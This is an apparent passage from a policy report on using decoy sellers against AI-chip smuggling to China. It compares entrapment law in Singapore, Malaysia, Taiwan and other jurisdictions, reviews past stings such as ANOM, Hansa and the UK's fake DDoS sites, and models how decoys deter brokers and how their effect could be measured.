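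Singapore's courts give an entrapped defendant much less help. In the leading case, a group of solicitors suspected rival firms of paying estate agents for client referrals. They hired a private investigator, Jenny Lee, who posed as an estate agent with an invented buyer and asked a solicitor, Phyllis Tan, whether agents got any incentive. Tan offered a $200 shopping voucher, and Lee recorded her.

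The Singapore High Court decided that this wasn't entrapment. Lee had asked a question and left Tan to make the offer, and Tan could have said no. Although it didn't need to for this case, the court also explained what would happen if a defendant had been entrapped.

First, the court held that Singapore's Evidence Act makes all relevant evidence admissible unless a law provides otherwise, so a judge can't exclude a recording because the agent behaved unfairly. An earlier ruling had excluded evidence from a private investigator whose own illegal act had caused the copyright offences. The court rejected that exception, partly because it would let an investigator's trivial offence defeat a case about a serious one.

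Second, the court refused to follow Looseley. It accepted that state entrapment can be an abuse of the government's power, but did not consider it an abuse of the court's process. The constitution gives decisions about prosecution to the attorney-general, and judges can intervene only if a prosecution is unconstitutional, for example because it is really meant to do something other than punish an offender. The Singaporean judges worried more about taking over the attorney-general's job than about the English judges' concern that a court which convicts an entrapped defendant becomes a party to what the police did.

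The Singapore High Court also found that entrapment was no substantive defence in *Mohamed Emran bin Mohamed Ali v Public Prosecutor* (2008), a case about an undercover drug purchase. The weakness of this approach is that a defendant with a good complaint has to rely largely on the restraint of the officials who brought the case.

Although these rulings make recordings safe to use, an American agent working in Singapore still faces legal risk. The court noted that in entrapment the agent always commits an offence first, by encouraging the crime, and that officers are subject to the law like everyone else.

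### Singapore's fraud charge

Singapore has no specific offence of diverting American chips, and it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers items on a national list. According to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, that list is based on a multilateral munitions list and the European Union's list of dual-use goods. A server might still meet a specification on the national list, so prosecutors would need to check the model.

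Singapore's $390 million server case rests on charges of fraud by false representation to suppliers. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors allege that three executives of the Aperia group told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. They accuse a fourth person, Li Ming, of telling Supermicro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out.

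To prove these charges, prosecutors in Singapore have to show that the statements were false and dishonest, but not that a server reached China, that its chips exceeded an American performance limit, or that anyone needed an American licence. The servers' route is still useful evidence, since a company that immediately sent them to Malaysia would struggle to claim that it had meant to use them. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American export statute.

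The case hasn't reached a verdict. In July 2026, prosecutors added money-laundering charges and charged four companies. The four individuals charged by then had not entered pleas, and no report of a trial had appeared by early December. Police have blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and charged two companies linked to Shi. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, and that Shi allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. Five people and six companies now face charges.

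The charges against Shi may matter most for stings, because they reach a customer further down the chain who isn't accused of lying to Dell or Supermicro. If the courts accept this theory, someone who knowingly buys servers from a broker who gave a false certificate could also be charged. But the theory would be hard to use after a sting in which nothing was delivered, because the broker would have no proceeds to pass on. The purchases averaged about 22 servers, close to the order of 27 in the Lui case and small enough for a modest front company to offer.

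A decoy could also have helped the police gather evidence. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed, the cloud company in the Supermicro indictment, since February 2025. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Supermicro gave the police limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore.

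An agent posing as the supplier would have had the orders, certificates and emails from the start. Singapore might still have needed foreign records to show where the servers went, but it would not have needed a reluctant company's help to show what the buyer had promised.

Singapore seems willing to keep working with the United States, though neither of two statements by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong commits it to a joint sting. In November, Wong said the country could facilitate American checks on how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later, after the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, he said Singapore would continue its own investigation of the company (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*).

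### Malaysia and Taiwan

Malaysian courts are also fairly receptive to decoys. Malaysia's Evidence Act, like Singapore's, is based on a nineteenth-century Indian code that makes relevance the main test of admissibility. Malaysia's drug and anti-corruption laws expressly protect the evidence of an agent provocateur, someone who encourages a crime to expose it. Those laws wouldn't cover a chip case unless it involved bribery, so American officials should ask Malaysian prosecutors how a court would treat the agent's evidence under the general rules.

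Malaysia has the most direct local offence of the three. It requires a permit for American AI chips under a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that lets the government control goods not on its ordinary list. A broker who knowingly sends H200s from Penang to Shenzhen without the permit can break Malaysian law as well as American law. Malaysian prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the broker lied to a supplier, so it matters less whether the agent posed as an honest or a crooked dealer. The permit rule covers goods leaving or passing through the country, so it doesn't obviously apply to a sale from one Malaysian data centre to another.

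Taiwan's courts generally admit evidence from a sting if the suspect already intended to commit the crime and the police only offered an opportunity. If the police created the intention, the courts treat the evidence as improperly obtained and exclude it, which usually means an acquittal. American law draws a similar distinction. When police pose as drug buyers without intending to complete the purchase, Taiwanese courts commonly convict the seller of an attempt. Prosecutors might try a similar approach against a buyer who ordered servers from a decoy, if the local offence covers attempts.

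Finding that offence may be the harder part, because breaking an American licensing rule isn't in itself a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan's own Foreign Trade Act requires permits for exporting listed "strategic high-tech commodities", and in 2025 the government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers. But some breaches of the Act lead only to fines or a ban on trading, and whether a shipment is criminal depends on the product, the destination and the customer. If the shipment isn't criminal, prosecutors may still be able to charge someone with falsifying business records. A decoy in Taiwan should therefore keep every false invoice and shipping form, even if the buyer has spoken openly about China.

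### Operation Trojan Shield

Operation Trojan Shield tested a false-flag seller in more legal systems than any other known sting. In 2018, after the authorities closed a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, an informant offered the FBI a new encrypted device called ANOM. The informant sold it through distributors whom criminals already trusted. Buyers thought they were buying a secure phone from someone on their side, but the phone secretly sent the police a copy of every message.

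The Australian Federal Police began with a trial of about 50 phones and found that all the users were involved in crime. By June 2021 the operation had supplied more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries, and police had collected about 27 million messages. Police announced more than 800 arrests and seizures including over eight tonnes of cocaine and $48 million in cash and cryptocurrency.

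The FBI needed help from other countries to read the messages. Lithuania, which for years the authorities identified only as a "third country", hosted a server under a local court order and passed the data to the FBI. The FBI then shared it with police elsewhere, who mostly made arrests and brought charges under their own countries' laws. The United States avoided hundreds of extraditions this way, but defence lawyers in each country could challenge the evidence.

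Defendants in Australia argued that the police had intercepted their messages without the right warrant. South Australia's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2024 because the phones copied each message before it began to travel over the telecommunications system. While the defendants were pursuing the point in the High Court, Parliament passed a law confirming that collecting the messages this way had not been interception. The High Court upheld that law in October 2025.

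German courts at first disagreed about whether to admit ANOM messages as evidence. A Munich appeals court refused to in 2023, partly because nobody could examine the foreign court order. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that German courts could use the messages to prove serious crimes. It relied on the trust that European Union countries place in one another's courts. It also didn't regard the operation as indiscriminate surveillance, because the phones were expensive and circulated among criminals. The Federal Constitutional Court turned down a challenge later that year.

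These rulings are encouraging for joint operations but give less guidance on entrapment. ANOM's customers bought phones and then arranged their own drug deals, so they could hardly claim that selling them the phones was entrapment. They complained mainly about privacy and secrecy. With a decoy chip seller, the sale is part of the alleged crime, so a court will examine the agent's offer much more closely. The decoy repairer discussed earlier would be closer to ANOM, because the agent would learn about smuggling that customers had already carried out.

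### One offer in several courts

Suppose an agent with no grounds for suspicion calls a broker every week for two months, lowering the price of ten H200 servers until the broker orders them for Shenzhen. An English judge would probably stop the case, and the European Court of Human Rights would probably find incitement. A Taiwanese court might well exclude the evidence because the agent had created the broker's intention to commit the crime. An Australian judge would not stop the trial for entrapment alone, but could exclude the evidence. Recordings of the calls would be admissible in Singapore and probably in Malaysia.

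Most of the servers pass through Singapore, but running the operation to Singapore's standard would be a mistake because the broker might be arrested on a trip to London or have a partner in Taipei. An agency that records its grounds for suspicion, gets approval first and lets the buyer propose the crime will have evidence that most of these courts can use. It also needs a lawyer in each likely country to check the local offence before the agent quotes a price.

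| Place | Main test | Remedy if police go too far | Is diverting US-controlled chips a local offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries under the European Convention | Did the police incite the crime, or investigate in an essentially passive way? | Exclude the evidence, or something equivalent | Depends on national law |
| England | Did the police offer only an unexceptional opportunity? | Stay of the prosecution | Depends on the item and destination; a lie to a supplier may be fraud |
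| Australia | Does the public interest in a conviction outweigh the police misconduct? | Exclude the evidence; approved controlled operations are lawful | Depends on the item and destination; a lie to a supplier may be fraud |
| Singapore | Is the evidence relevant, and the prosecution constitutional? | No exclusion or stay for entrapment alone | Not in itself; fraud by false representation if the buyer lies to the supplier |
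| Malaysia | Mainly whether the evidence is relevant | Exclusion appears unlikely | Yes, exporting or transshipping without a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 |
| Taiwan | Did the police offer an opportunity or create the intention? | Exclude the evidence, usually leading to acquittal | Sometimes, under the Foreign Trade Act; falsifying business records is a separate offence |

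## Measuring whether decoy sellers reduce smuggling

An agency could follow all these rules, convict ten brokers, and still barely reduce the flow of chips to China. Arrests mostly measure the agency's effort. A decoy programme succeeds if fewer chips reach China, chips cost more there, deals take longer, or officials learn who runs and pays for the trade.

The number of smuggled chips reaching China is the most important measure and the hardest to observe. Estimates for 2024 range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, too wide a range to detect a 10% fall. Prices and waiting times are easier to track. Press reports collected by CNAS suggest that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. If buyers later had to wait six months, smuggling would have become harder, though not necessarily because of decoys.

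### The chance of meeting a decoy

Decoys can deter people who never meet one. A broker who knows that some dealers are decoys, but not which ones, has to treat every unfamiliar dealer as a risk. An offer to sell without asking questions becomes less attractive, because an agent might make it too. The broker may want a discount, spend weeks checking the dealer, or drop the deal.

A simple model shows how large the risk could be. Suppose that 21 real distributors and 3 decoys sell AI servers, and a broker approaches 4 of the 24 at random. The chance that the first is real is 21/24, the chance that the second is also real is 20/23, and so on. The chance of meeting at least one decoy is:

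1 − (21 × 20 × 19 × 18) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.44

Three decoys would therefore meet almost half of such brokers. But deterrence depends on how many decoys brokers believe there are. If they thought there were six, they would put the risk of meeting one at 66 per cent, and if they had never heard of decoys, they would not consider the risk at all.

Real brokers don't choose sellers at random. CNAS cites a smuggler who said he got thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives. If a broker already knows three real distributors and approaches only one stranger, chosen from the remaining 18 real distributors and 3 decoys, the risk of approaching a decoy falls to 14 per cent.

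Arrests also use up decoys, since the court papers may reveal the front company. With one decoy left, a broker who makes four random approaches has an 18 per cent chance of meeting it, compared with 5 per cent for a broker who approaches one stranger.

A buyer whose chips come from a corrupt insider, as alleged in the Supermicro case, has no risk of meeting a decoy seller. If such deals made up four-fifths of the trade by value, and the remaining brokers each approached one seller they didn't know, three decoys would reach about 3 per cent of the trade.

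The model also fits large fake cloud companies poorly. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird estimated that shell companies buying small lots from distributors could smuggle about 1,500 Nvidia chips in 2025, while cloud companies buying in bulk could smuggle 14,000. Both figures now look far too low, but the comparison suggests that decoys would miss the route that could carry more chips.

The broker is also less likely to meet a decoy when there are more sellers. With three decoys and 200 small resellers to choose from instead of 21 distributors, a broker who approached four sellers would have only a 6 per cent chance of meeting a decoy.

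The 132 listings that CNAS found on Chinese marketplaces, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards, are a rough sign of how easily people in China can buy smuggled chips, but they are the wrong denominator here. The model concerns a broker who is still trying to get chips out of the lawful supply chain, while these sellers are inside China and their chips, if genuine, have already been smuggled. One seller can also post several listings, and CNAS thinks some are fake or for counterfeit goods.

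### What the risk costs a broker

Whether a given risk deters a broker depends on the profit. Let G be the gain from a successful deal, L the loss from an arrest, and p the chance of arrest. The broker's expected profit is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The deal stops being worthwhile when p exceeds G / (G + L).

Ten servers cost $2.8 million at the manufacturer's price of $280,000 each. If the broker resells them for one and a half to two times that price, the range Epoch AI gives, the broker makes $1.4 million to $2.8 million before expenses. Suppose the broker thinks an arrest would be as bad as losing $10 million, counting seized money, legal costs and years in prison. That figure is a guess, and many people would put it higher. Suppose also that agents arrest half of the brokers who meet a decoy, and the others complete their deals.

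| How the broker finds chips | Chance of meeting a decoy | Chance of arrest | Expected profit if chips sell for 1.5 times their cost | Expected profit if chips sell for twice their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an insider | 0 | 0 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Four random approaches, three decoys | 44% | 22% | Loss of $1.1 million | About zero |
| Four random approaches, one decoy left | 18% | 9% | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
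| One stranger, three decoys | 14% | 7% | $0.6 million | $1.9 million |
| One stranger, one decoy left | 5% | 3% | $1.1 million | $2.5 million |

The broker breaks even at a 12 per cent chance of arrest with the lower markup and 22 per cent with the higher one. Three decoys would stop a rational broker who picks sellers at random, but would only cut the expected profit of one who mostly uses trusted contacts from $1.4 million to $0.6 million. That cut might still deter someone with a good legal business.

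Recent prices make deterrence much harder. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. That implies a markup of at least $2.7 million per server, or $27 million on ten. A broker who kept all of it would break even only if the chance of arrest were 73 per cent. Resellers and forwarders take a share, but even a tenth of that markup would match the most profitable case in the table.

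Enforcement can partly defeat itself if it makes chips scarcer, because prices then rise, giving brokers more reason to take bigger risks. Smugglers can also afford some losses. CNAS estimated that they can probably spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS can spend on enforcing the AI chip controls.

### Buyers who never leave China

A buyer who stays in China has almost no chance of arrest, so the threat of 20 years in an American prison is nearly irrelevant. In the formula, p is close to zero, so the expected loss is small even when the penalty is very large.

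These buyers can still lose money. Suppose a Chinese customer orders the same ten servers through a broker, and there is a 22 per cent chance that agents seize the payment. If the customer has paid a 12 per cent deposit, or $336,000, the expected loss is about $74,000, less than 3 per cent of the purchase price. If the customer has paid in full, the expected loss is $616,000. The customer may insist that the broker bear this risk, but the broker will probably charge more for doing so.

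Chinese buyers already face some of the danger that decoys pose, because of ordinary fraud. A buyer who sends a deposit for servers that don't exist loses it whether the seller is a fraudster or an FBI agent, so decoys may add less fear than the model predicts.

Delay also harms buyers. If a server is useful for about three years, waiting three more months wastes about 8 per cent of its life. A laboratory racing to train a model may care more about the delay than the deposit. But chips don't always lose value quickly. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled, to as much as $82,000.

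### The Dutch takeover of Hansa

No published study appears to have measured whether decoy sellers reduce chip smuggling. The closest evidence comes from illegal online markets, where researchers can count sellers, visits and sales.

Hansa was a drug market on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. Dutch police took control of it on 20 June 2017, after the arrest of two administrators in Germany. They ran the site for 27 days and switched off the encryption of personal messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses. Meanwhile, the FBI shut down a much larger market, AlphaBay, without saying so. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, and its user numbers rose eightfold, according to Europol's director (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2017).

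During the operation, police monitored more than 50,000 transactions and obtained about 10,000 addresses of foreign buyers, DutchNews.nl (2017) reported. American and Dutch officers later used the data to visit suspected opioid buyers at home, according to the DEA (2018). But to collect the data, police kept a drug market open for almost a month.

There is some evidence that the takeover also frightened sellers. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied 220 vendors who joined a rival, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. By matching usernames and encryption keys, they traced 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, but only about 2 per cent of the 220 came from Hansa alone. They found no visible history for the other 89, but suspect that many were experienced vendors who had given up their names, and with them their reputations and customers.

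That would hurt the vendors, but the evidence is indirect. Some of the 89 may have been new to the business. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its vendors would have moved to Dream Market in any case. The study ended about six weeks after Hansa closed.

Bradley and Stringhini (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, read users' comments on two Reddit forums. Some users worried that the next popular market would also be a police trap, which is the fear that decoys are meant to create. Yet in about 85 per cent of the comments that stated a plan, people said they would keep trading, often only in small deals with vendors they trusted. The figure had been about 93 per cent after AlphaBay vanished but before users knew that police were responsible. The difference is modest, and people may not do what they say on a forum.

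Dittus (2017), in *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?*, estimated weekly trade from buyers' reviews and found that total sales returned to their earlier level less than a month after the Hansa operation. The operation is good evidence that a decoy can collect information, but the quick recovery makes it much weaker evidence that a decoy can shrink a market.

### Britain's fake sites for cyberattacks

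A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Some sites sell these attacks for a few dollars a month. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake versions of these sites that collected the details of customers who registered instead of giving them attack tools. It planned to warn the British customers and pass information about the others to foreign police.

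The National Crime Agency was trying to weaken trust in the whole market. Its *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) reported that several thousand people had accessed the sites. The agency identified one site but refused to say how many others there were, so that customers "can't be sure who is actually behind them".

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of what happened. The fake sites supported an FBI operation that seized 49 web addresses in December 2022. They received 7,001 visits over two months, including 1,234 on their busiest day, but were mostly inactive after about a week. On average, each fake site drew about four times as many visits as a seized or reopened site.

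The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the December seizures, but the drop lasted six weeks at most. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, with no clear effect on attacks. Vu and colleagues used web traffic and four sets of attack records, so the short duration is fairly well established. They couldn't separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures, or fully separate it from the usual dip around Christmas. Some of the researchers had helped the police with the operation.

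Changes in attitude may have lasted longer. Vu and colleagues found that forum users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, and less likely to claim that the services were legal. The National Crime Agency has continued to target these services, and in July 2024 it took over a real site that it blamed for tens of thousands of attacks a week (*NCA infiltrates world’s most prolific DDoS-for-hire service*, 2024).

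Advertising was much cheaper and seems to have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for DDoS services that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, and the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers were young and had thought the services were legal, so they learned something new from the warning. Chip brokers who forge certificates already know the law, but similar advertisements might reach small dealers who don't.

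### Displacement

When police close one illegal market, much of the trade moves to others. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 unexpected market closures. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. The median user who moved to another market had traded about ten times as much as the median user who didn't, so closures mostly drove away small customers. Many of these closures were thefts by the markets' own administrators rather than police operations, but users had to find a new market either way.

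Illegal sellers prepare for shutdowns. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a DDoS service that police seized in December 2018. Within three days it was popular again at a new address, which someone had registered in June and left unused. After the drug market Archetyp closed in June 2025, vendors reappeared on forums within hours, according to the Global Initiative's *an archetypal drug market*.

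Chip smugglers would find it harder to recover this fast. Anyone can set up another website, but a broker who loses a supplier still needs chips that Nvidia designed and an authorised company sold. Decoys should therefore disrupt chip smuggling more than they disrupted online drug sales. However, they may be less effective against a smuggler who can make a fortune through one dishonest executive, without relying on strangers as drug sellers do.

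An agency also has to decide which kinds of displacement count as failure. A broker who fears decoys may switch from Texas dealers to Malaysian ones, in which case the chips still reach China. But if the fear leads a Chinese company to apply for licensed H200s or buy slower Chinese chips, the export controls are working more or less as intended. The worst result would be for decoys to remove amateur smugglers and leave their customers to a few well-connected ones, who are harder to catch.

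### Harm to lawful traders

Nobody had a lawful reason to shop on the fake DDoS sites, but most people who contact a server dealer want to make a lawful purchase. A data centre in Ohio might spend a month negotiating with a decoy seller that will never deliver. Agents should turn lawful customers away before they pay a deposit or miss a deadline.

Decoy sellers could also hurt honest dealers. If buyers learn that some small, unfamiliar dealers are federal agents, even lawful buyers may prefer a large distributor they already know. New companies would suffer most of this harm, and the agency would probably never hear about it.

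Decoys could also cost Nvidia licensed sales in China. The country's internet regulator had already labelled some American graphics products a security risk and asked about possible backdoors, according to *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus. News that American agents had shipped disabled chips or hidden trackers might add to that suspicion.

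### Telling whether decoys made the difference

Chinese black-market prices in 2026 show how easily an agency could overstate a decoy seller's effect. In June, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan (a little under $600,000). James linked rising prices to a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. No decoy seller is known to have operated in that period, but if BIS had opened one in January, it could have cited the doubling as proof that it worked.

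New rules also affect chip sales. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that a firm called GPU Mart attributed a surge in B300 sales to the November rule on remote access. An analyst who saw only the sales might conclude that smuggling had become easier.

The study of the Google advertisements suggests a better method, which is to compare Britain with countries where the advertisements didn't run. BIS could start decoys among dealers who serve Malaysia a year before it does the same for Thailand, and compare prices and delivery times on the two routes during that year. If smugglers moved from Malaysia to Thailand, the comparison would make decoys look more effective than they were, so BIS would also have to track total smuggling. Random inspections of chips listed in a registry would help BIS estimate that total.

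A few large smuggling deals could hide the effect of decoy sellers. BIS would probably need several years of data to detect it, and export rules are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

### What an agency could publish

The National Crime Agency revealed that it ran fake sites without saying how many. BIS could similarly publish annual totals for all its undercover work while withholding the number of fronts, their locations and the products they offer. It could also delay sensitive figures until the related cases had finished, and combine the figures for years with very few cases.

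| Measure | What it would tell the public | How to protect operations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips seized before export | How much hardware agents stopped | Combine decoys with other tools |
| Previously unknown companies and bank accounts identified | Whether decoys produce new information | Publish totals after cases close |
| Share of those leads that produced a charge, a seizure or a refused licence | Whether the information was useful | Publish totals after cases close |
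| Prices and delivery times for two or three chip models in China | Whether chips are becoming scarcer | Use public listings and press reports |
| Share of people approached who refused to break the law | Whether agents chose their targets well | Publish a range, two years late |
| Acquittals and dropped cases | Whether the evidence was good enough | Court records are mostly public already |
| Complaints and lost deposits among lawful customers | Harm to honest trade | Publish totals only |

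BIS should count only real chips as seized. If a broker orders 80 chips from a decoy that has none, the arrest keeps 80 chips out of China only if the broker would otherwise have found a real seller and the customer doesn't get the chips through someone else. BIS could report the value of such orders separately, but counting them as seizures would reward agents for talking brokers into larger orders.

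The Government Accountability Office could check the figures in confidence, including the number of decoys and what each one cost. It could also compare a year of decoy work with a year of the same agents working on inspections or payment records, which would be more useful than comparing decoy work with doing nothing.
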